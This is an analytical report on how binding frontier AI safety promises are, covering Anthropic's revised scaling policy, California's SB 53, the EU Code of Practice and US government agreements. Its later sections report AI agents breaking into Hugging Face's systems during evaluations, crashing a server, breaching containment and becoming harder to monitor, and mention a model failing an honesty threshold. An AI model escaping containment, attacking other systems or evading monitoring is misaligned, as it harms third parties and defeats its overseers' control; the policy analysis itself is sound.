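In version 3.4 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it will maintain or improve a specific set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. Anthropic's legal document also sorts models into tiers for these weapons, but according to Gallagher it attaches no binding safeguards to those tiers.

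Gallagher is a critic, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI made a compatible judgement when they had to choose one of Anthropic's documents to score for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They picked the RSP because it was more comprehensive.

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its "frontier AI framework", and each company has designated its new document as that framework. Bonta could argue that the voluntary document counts too, because it also sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI gives that argument some support by writing that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and by referring readers of the legal one to an appendix of the other for details of how it governs deployment. Anthropic separates its documents more clearly. It says in a footnote to the RSP that the policy does not adopt any statutory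 definition of catastrophic risk and that separate compliance frameworks deal with laws such as SB 53.

The argument would probably fail for most of the voluntary promises, including OpenAI's promise to halt. SB 53 probably does not require a company to keep these promises, although a company can still get into legal trouble if it misleads people about whether it keeps them.

The legal documents do cover more risks. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), but manipulation is one of the four categories in its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the legal document includes incidents with more than 50 deaths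 or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which the RSP no longer lists. These laws seem to have made companies address more kinds of risk and smaller disasters, without making their commitments much firmer.

### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

Two months after Anthropic published its compliance framework, it rewrote the RSP. In the previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the two versions in detail. These are the main changes:

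| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No general promise to pause; Anthropic would delay if it had a clear lead over competitors |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states | Required at a future level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
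| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Only a higher threshold remains, with no required explanation |
| Overall risk reports | Not required | Every three to six months, including some models used only inside Anthropic |
| Goals for future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific goals, which are "not hard commitments" |

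Anthropic also kept a senior officer responsible for the policy, a way for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a yearly outside check that it had followed its main procedures. It added a promise to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic 2026, version history). But any company is free to do that, and the old policy had gone further by specifying when Anthropic would pause.

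The main reason Anthropic gives is competition. It argues that if it stopped to add safeguards while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, also argued that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a costly slowdown. He does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before the rewrite, though, Anthropic had said that its assessments of whether models could do an entry-level researcher's job were becoming more subjective than it would like, and version 3.0 then removed that threshold.

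Fear of SB 53 does not explain the rewrite well. Anthropic was already using a separate document to meet its duties under the law. Even if SB 53 had covered the RSP, Anthropic could have legally dropped the pause commitment by publishing the new version with a justification, which it did anyway. Legal risk better explains why Anthropic has two documents, although its stated reason is that best practice may differ from what the law requires.

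The old promise was also weaker than many readers thought. From the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

### Promises were weakening before SB 53

Stelling and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of what the frameworks promise. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), with less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

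Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing commitment on each criterion. Safeguards against loss of control were especially weak, with a median of 6%.

These scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company can break its promises and still score high, while a cautious company that publishes little scores low. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy but not either company's legal document, so it cannot show directly whether SB 53 weakened the frameworks.

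Two other companies weakened their frameworks during 2025. Between February and August, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases with a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind removed numerical benchmarks from its cyber thresholds and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing its risks with competitors'. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. SB 53 was not yet law, but California legislators were already debating it, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August. The companies may have been preparing for regulation, responding to competitors or correcting promises they considered badly designed.

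Comparing larger developers with those too small for SB 53's duty to follow a framework could help separate these explanations, because both groups face many of the same competitors. If only the larger companies' promises became vaguer, the law would be a more likely cause. But there are few of these smaller developers, and they differ from the largest companies in many other ways.

Without a law, a company can also publish a precise promise and then ignore it. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. If SB 53 had been in force, xAI would have had good reason to keep to the limit, but also to avoid publishing a numerical limit at all.

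### What happened to privacy policies and climate claims

Privacy law offers some evidence of how companies react to legal risk. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared 6,278 privacy policies from before and after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The policies became longer and covered more of companies' data practices. They also became more specific on average, though in many of them the wider coverage came with vaguer wording. This is mildly encouraging, but the EU law prescribes much of what a policy must disclose and backs this with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, whereas SB 53 mostly lets AI developers decide what to promise.

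Canada's experience with climate claims is less encouraging. In June 2024 its parliament began requiring companies to support claims about the environmental benefits of their business with evidence gathered by an internationally recognised method. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies that had promised net-zero emissions by 2050, removed the content from its website and blamed the new law. That explanation is unusually clear evidence that the companies feared legal action, though the removal does not show that they changed their plans or that their claims had been true.

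The Canadian rule applied to public claims wherever a company made them, so the oil companies could not avoid it by moving their claims to a voluntary document. SB 53's duty to comply applies only to the company's framework, which may be one reason AI developers still make detailed promises elsewhere. A law that made every published safety promise binding would cover those promises too, but some developers might respond by saying less.

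### Is a smaller promise always worse?

Williams and Freund first disliked version 3 of Anthropic's policy but came to see it more positively. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise on paper but use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the risks. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep.

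Candour helps people outside the company because they can stop relying on a safeguard it was never going to provide. But the old promise also gave Anthropic a stronger reason not to release a dangerous model, because everyone would see that it had broken its word. As Williams and Freund acknowledge, a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release is unlikely to cause the same outcry. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

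When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices. That is true of the practices the statute requires, but SB 53 does not require a company to announce when it drops a safeguard found only in a voluntary policy.

Anthropic's voluntary policy sets a stricter deadline for publishing changes than the law does. The company promises to publish a new version of the RSP by the day it takes effect. SB 53 allows up to 30 days after a material update, and OpenAI gives itself the full 30 days for its legal document.

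Developers also continue to make some new voluntary promises. In September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was developing a framework for reporting cases of misalignment during training, testing and use. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said existing US transparency laws would not cover the incidents that had prompted concern. OpenAI was therefore offering to do more than the law required, but in a form that might not be enforceable under SB 53.

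### Would minimum standards prevent dilution?

If legal risk tempts companies to promise less, lawmakers can set a minimum. SB 53 sets a minimum only for which topics a framework must address, which helps explain why the legal documents are broad. ARI notes that a large developer could still state, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

METR (2025) notes in a model framework for developers that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. A regulator could use that standard to object to a framework that falls behind those of other companies.

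Gallagher doubts that audits alone would help. She thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with. She prefers the model of American financial reporting, in which an expert private body writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees that body. She cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of detailed standards as a possible strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define best practices. That is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of statutes, but a weaker objection to Gallagher's proposal, because an expert body could update its standards without waiting for legislators.

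Common standards would also address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause, that competitors might not stop. In June Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would require all frontier developers to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, show how they had reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results.

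## What does signing the EU Code of Practice oblige a developer to do?

The European Union already has a law similar to the one Anthropic proposed. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet those duties. A company that signs it makes promises far more detailed than the Act's requirements, but the Commission can fine the company only for breaking the Act.

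### The Act, the Code and the company's own framework

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Under Article 53, these companies must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

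Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The company must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
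- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

These duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code, but they are general. The Act does not say which evaluations a company should run or how much risk is too much. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice to fill in the details. Independent experts drafted the current Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

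A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing its own Safety and Security Framework. The Code prescribes much of what goes in this frontier safety framework. Its promises have less direct legal force than those in a framework under California's SB 53, which makes breaking the framework illegal in itself. A company that breaks its EU framework breaches the Code, but the Commission must still show that the company fell short of Article 55.

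### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) contains ten commitments. The most important concerns whether a model's risks are acceptable. Before release, the company must identify the systemic risks, test the model for them, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and compare the results with criteria in its framework. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. This closely resembles the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high.

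The company still sets its own criteria, but it has less freedom than under the Seoul commitments. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin to allow for uncertainties, such as tests not revealing everything a model can do.

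OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for manipulation, so OpenAI appears to fall short of the Code on this point if it relies on that document in Europe.

These are the chapter's main deadlines:

| What the company commits to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approve its framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release |
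| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of approving it or an update |
| Assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is good reason to doubt either |
| Give the AI Office a Model Report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report |
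| Update the report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Report a serious incident | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Send a final incident report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The Model Report is the most useful of these documents for enforcement. In it, the company must give a detailed justification for the release, all the relevant evaluation results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it to. The AI Office can therefore compare a company's promises with its test results without first suspecting a breach, whereas California's attorney general sees only what the company publishes unless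 he demands more.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, the Midas Project could not tell whether OpenAI had assigned tiers privately, but the AI Office should be able to.

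The Code also normally requires a signatory to include independent evaluators in its tests before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot usually delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office has held a workshop on who should qualify, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers evaluators' skills and independence.

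The Code divides responsibility for risk within a company among its board, executives, operational teams and auditors. The steps a larger company can take to satisfy this commitment include putting a board committee in charge of oversight and assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for this part of the Code, which should make it easier to tell whether a company has complied.

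Many of the Code's other requirements depend on the word "appropriate". The Code defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company's own preference is not enough. The company and the AI Office could still argue for a long time about whether a safeguard meets that definition, which is much harder to settle than whether a report arrived within five days.

### Who signed and who refused

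Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the Commission's page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some other signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are not known for training models near the frontier, so the safety chapter may never apply to them.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

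Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the best-known Chinese developers is on the list of signatories either, although Zhipu.ai joined the Seoul commitments.

Meta must comply with Article 55 even though it refused to sign the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that haven't signed must demonstrate compliance by other means. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that these companies could compare their own measures with the Code's, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore likely to influence how the Commission judges Meta too.

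### What a signature changes in law

The main benefit of signing is that it gives a developer an accepted way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to its own text. European harmonised standards will offer companies more protection once they exist, because the Act presumes that a company following such a standard complies with the duties it covers, and it makes no such presumption for the Code.

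A developer that breaches the Code does not automatically breach the Act. A company that reports a cyberattack on the sixth day has missed the Code's five-day deadline, but it might still persuade the Commission that it reported "without undue delay", which is all that Article 55 requires. That would be harder to argue because the company had agreed that five days was reasonable, and the Commission could use the Code as evidence of what the Act's general words mean in practice.

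Signing also affects how the AI Office supervises a company. Article 89 allows the office to monitor whether companies adhere to approved codes, and the Commission has said it will focus on this when supervising signatories. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi reported an expectation that signatories would face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. That seems likely for a company that made an honest mistake. A company that knowingly ignored a commitment it had signed might get no reduction, since its signature would show that it knew what to do.

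Because signing is voluntary, a company could presumably withdraw. It would then lose the easier way of showing compliance but would still have all its duties under Article 55. While it remains a signatory, it cannot weaken its framework as freely as it could under SB 53, because it must record how and why it made each change and keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art".

### The powers that began in August 2026

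The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not postpone these powers. It delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties apply to particular uses of AI and are separate from the duties for general-purpose models. The amendment also gives the AI Office a larger role in supervising products that a company builds on its own model.

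Since 2 August the Commission, acting mainly through the AI Office, has been able to:

1. demand documents and information from a company
2. test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's information is insufficient or there may be a systemic risk
3. require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
4. impose fines

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the €15 million matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company that earned revenue at Anthropic's recent rate for a full year, the maximum would be about $2 billion, far above SB 53's $1 million per violation.

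The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

Article 93 also lets the Commission make a voluntary promise binding. Before ordering a company to act, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with it. If the company offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and close the matter. Such a decision resembles an American consent order. When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must take into account both these promises and commitments made in a code.

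### What happens if a signatory skips a promised evaluation?

Suppose a signatory writes in its framework that outside biologists will test every new flagship model before release, to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The company falls behind schedule and releases a model without the test.

It has probably broken the Code, since signatories commit to carrying out the measures in their frameworks. It could try to rely on one of the exceptions for outside evaluation, for instance by showing that it had searched for qualified biologists and found none, but being in a hurry is not an exception.

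The AI Office should find out about the omission quickly, because the company must either include any available reports from its outside evaluators in the Model Report or justify their absence. The company could conceal the omission, but if the AI Office later sends a formal request for information, a misleading answer can bring a separate fine, even if the model turns out to be safe.

Whether the company has also broken the Act depends on what else it did. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation but does not mention outside biologists or the company's framework. If its own staff tested thoroughly for biological risks, the company could argue that it met the legal duty. The AI Office could reply that the company signed the Code, which treats outside evaluation as part of good practice. If nobody tested for biological risks, the company would have very little defence.

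The AI Office would probably first ask for the missing test. The company might offer to complete it within a month and limit access to the model until then, and the Commission could make that offer binding. If the company refused, the Commission could test the model itself. If the test revealed a serious risk, the Commission could order the company to restrict the model or take it off the EU market. A fine close to the maximum seems unlikely if the company skipped only one test and soon completed it.

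Under SB 53, the same omission would be easier to punish, because the company would have failed to follow its own framework, however good its other tests were. But California would find it harder to discover the omission, and the fine would be far smaller.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

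The summer's incidents soon became the AI Office's main test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI told the office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. California's emergency office concluded that the same attack fell below its reporting threshold. The EU rules suited this attack better because the Code specifically lists cyberattacks and does not require anyone to be hurt.

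Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, such as a death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A model's escape might not have to be reported if it did no damage. Under the Code, companies are to consider "near misses" when they assess risks, but they have no deadline for reporting one on its own.

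On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

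The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the office asked both companies about every case in which a model breached containment. The office also asked whether each case affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission wanted to know more about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or ordered a company to withdraw a model.

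OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) believe this exclusion covers the companies' tests. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test stops being a laboratory exercise when the model enters another company's servers. However, the Act's definition of real-world testing describes planned trials, which these were not.

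The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires companies to assess risks from the "development" of systemic-risk models. That word would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release. The Code is clearer, because signatories commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, including development. But if the lawyers are right, a signatory could break that part of the Code without breaking the Act, and the Commission could not fine it. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that Google has reported a similar incident, so the question affects at least three of the largest signatories.

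The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office could receive a complete Model Report on time and not know whether it is accurate.

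### Could breaking the Code mislead consumers?

EU consumer law offers another way to enforce the Code, and it doesn't depend on the AI Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is Europe's rough equivalent of the American law on deception. Unlike the American statute, it has a rule written specifically for codes of conduct. Under Article 6(2)(b), a company misleads consumers if it breaks a commitment in a code that it has undertaken to follow, provided that:

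- the commitment is firm rather than aspirational, and someone can verify whether the company kept it
- the company says in its dealings with consumers that the code binds it
- the breach is likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as buying a product, that they would not otherwise have taken

For example, a furniture shop might display the logo of a code that bans wood from endangered forests, then sell tables made from that wood. The shop chose to join the code, but it cannot advertise its membership while ignoring the rules.

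The Code of Practice probably counts as a code of conduct, which the directive defines as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by a member state's law, that governs the behaviour of companies that undertake to follow it. A company might object that the Code is a tool for complying with a regulation, not a promise to consumers. But signing is voluntary, and the AI Act states that its rules do not affect EU consumer law.

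Much of the safety chapter fails the requirement that a commitment be firm and verifiable. A promise to use "appropriate" safeguards would probably fail. The promise to deliver a Model Report by the day of release is firm enough, but few people would choose a chatbot because of it. Consumers are more likely to care about the promise to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, but that is hard to verify because the company sets the criteria. The promise of outside testing may be the best candidate for enforcement. The testing either took place or did not, and a parent choosing a chatbot for the family might well prefer one that independent experts have examined. The directive protects only people who buy for purposes outside their work, so a sale to a business would not qualify.

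The company must also have told consumers that the Code binds it. A blog post announcing the signature to policymakers may not be closely enough connected to selling a product. A line on the subscription page saying "We follow the EU Code of Practice, so independent experts test our most advanced models" would be much better evidence. If the company had skipped the tests, that line could also be misleading under the directive's ordinary rules on false claims.

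National consumer authorities and courts enforce the directive, so a case would not have to wait for the AI Office. When authorities in several countries act together against a widespread breach, the maximum fine they can impose must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries. But the directive does not make the Code binding. In *Bankia* (2018), a case about a Spanish code for mortgage lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that member states do not have to give codes of conduct legal force. A signatory that never mentions the Code to its customers could therefore break it without breaching Article 6(2)(b).

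## Can agreements and contracts with governments bind a developer?

A public safety pledge usually isn't an enforceable contract because nobody gives the company anything in return. Governments can offer things developers want, such as purchase contracts or approval for a corporate restructuring. A government that trades one of these for a safety promise may be able to sue the company for breaking it. But some of the best-known agreements between governments and AI developers involve no such trade. This table lists the types of agreement from weakest to strongest.

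| Agreement | Is there a duty? | Can a breach be proved? | Who can enforce it? | What is the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Usually none | Yes, the agency knows whether it got access | Nobody | None |
| White House Accord | None | Yes for the deadlines, hardly for the quality of the work | Nobody directly | None |
| OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware | Yes, mostly about who decides on safety | With difficulty, from internal records | The two attorneys general | A court order |
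| Purchase contracts | Yes, if the promise is a term of the contract | It depends on the buyer's rights to information | The buyer and, in fraud cases, whistleblowers | Termination, exclusion, damages and penalties |

### Testing agreements

The American and British governments each have an institute that tests advanced AI models, and both rely on developers to cooperate. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. It normally uses such memoranda to record what the two sides intend to do,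 without binding them in law.

CAISI would know at once if a developer stopped sharing its models, but no statute lets it demand a model or block a release. The only legal duty of developers that take part is to be honest, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime even in a voluntary programme. A developer can therefore withhold its test results, but it risks prosecution if it knowingly submits false ones.

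On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The framework for this review is confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it.

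The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only, because the president in effect decides when companies may release their models. If so, developers have a strong reason to cooperate. But such pressure is a poor substitute for a legal duty, because no judge decides whether a company has kept its word and the government can relax the pressure without telling anyone.

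### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
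2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

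A company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and that "morally binding" was Trump's own description. Like the 2023 White House commitments, the accord also fails as a contract because the government promised nothing in exchange.

Outsiders could easily tell if a company failed to announce a timetable, but they would find it much harder to judge the quality of the auditing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a narrow task and keep the findings secret.

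Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable. He sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions open.

A company that breaks a commitment could still face action under other laws. By Kelley Drye's reasoning about the 2023 commitments, the FTC could act against a company that falsely told customers it had an outside auditor. If a company wrote the accord's commitments into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general could enforce them. The signatories accepted that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense.

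### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025, OpenAI made safety promises to two states in return for being able to restructure. It had started as a charity and later ran its business through a company that the charity controlled. It wanted to turn that company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

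Charity law gave the states their leverage over OpenAI. A charity must use its assets for the purpose it was set up for, which in OpenAI's case is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Members of the public usually cannot sue to protect those assets, so the state attorney general does. Delaware had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California had it because OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets are there.

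Either attorney general could have gone to court to try to block the restructuring. They let it proceed after OpenAI made 20 concessions, which appear in a memorandum of understanding with California and a "statement of no objection" from Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, published a report in September on how far OpenAI had complied. These are the main terms on safety:

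| What OpenAI agreed | What was publicly known by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the PBC's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The rule is in the PBC's charter, but how directors apply it is unknown |
| The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and can halt a model's release | Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested two delays |
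| The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | The nonprofit had no visible staff for overseeing the PBC |
| Within a year, a second director besides Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board | OpenAI had not named one, with the deadline in late October |
| The PBC reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | It had not published its first report, due at about the same time |

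These terms mostly settle who makes safety decisions and what they may consider, but leave the decisions to OpenAI. In the earlier example, a developer releases a model rated High without safeguard X. OpenAI's committee could stop such a release, but the agreements do not require it to. To challenge such a release under the agreements, the attorneys general would have to show that the PBC's directors put money ahead of the mission, or that OpenAI had denied the committee the power it was supposed to have.

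The attorneys general would need board minutes and internal messages to prove that. They are better placed than an outside critic to get these records, because OpenAI's leaders must meet with them regularly and one provision lets an attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own special voting rights. SB 53 requires no notice before a company weakens its framework.

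California's memorandum includes standard contractual provisions, so Attorney General Bonta could probably sue for breach of contract. Both attorneys general could also still use their powers under charity law to ask a judge to make the nonprofit's directors do their duty or, in a serious case, to remove the directors. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken the agreements can complain to the attorneys general but would struggle to enforce the agreements personally.

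### Has OpenAI kept these agreements?

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on five of the 20 commitments and "presumed compliant" on another eight, generally because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant" and found no definite breaches. The report is not neutral, since its signatories are lawyers and advocates from Encode and from LASST, the legal nonprofit that sued OpenAI the same month. But even critics looking hard for breaches could confirm little either way, so the main problem seems to be a lack of public information.

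Their biggest doubt concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved.

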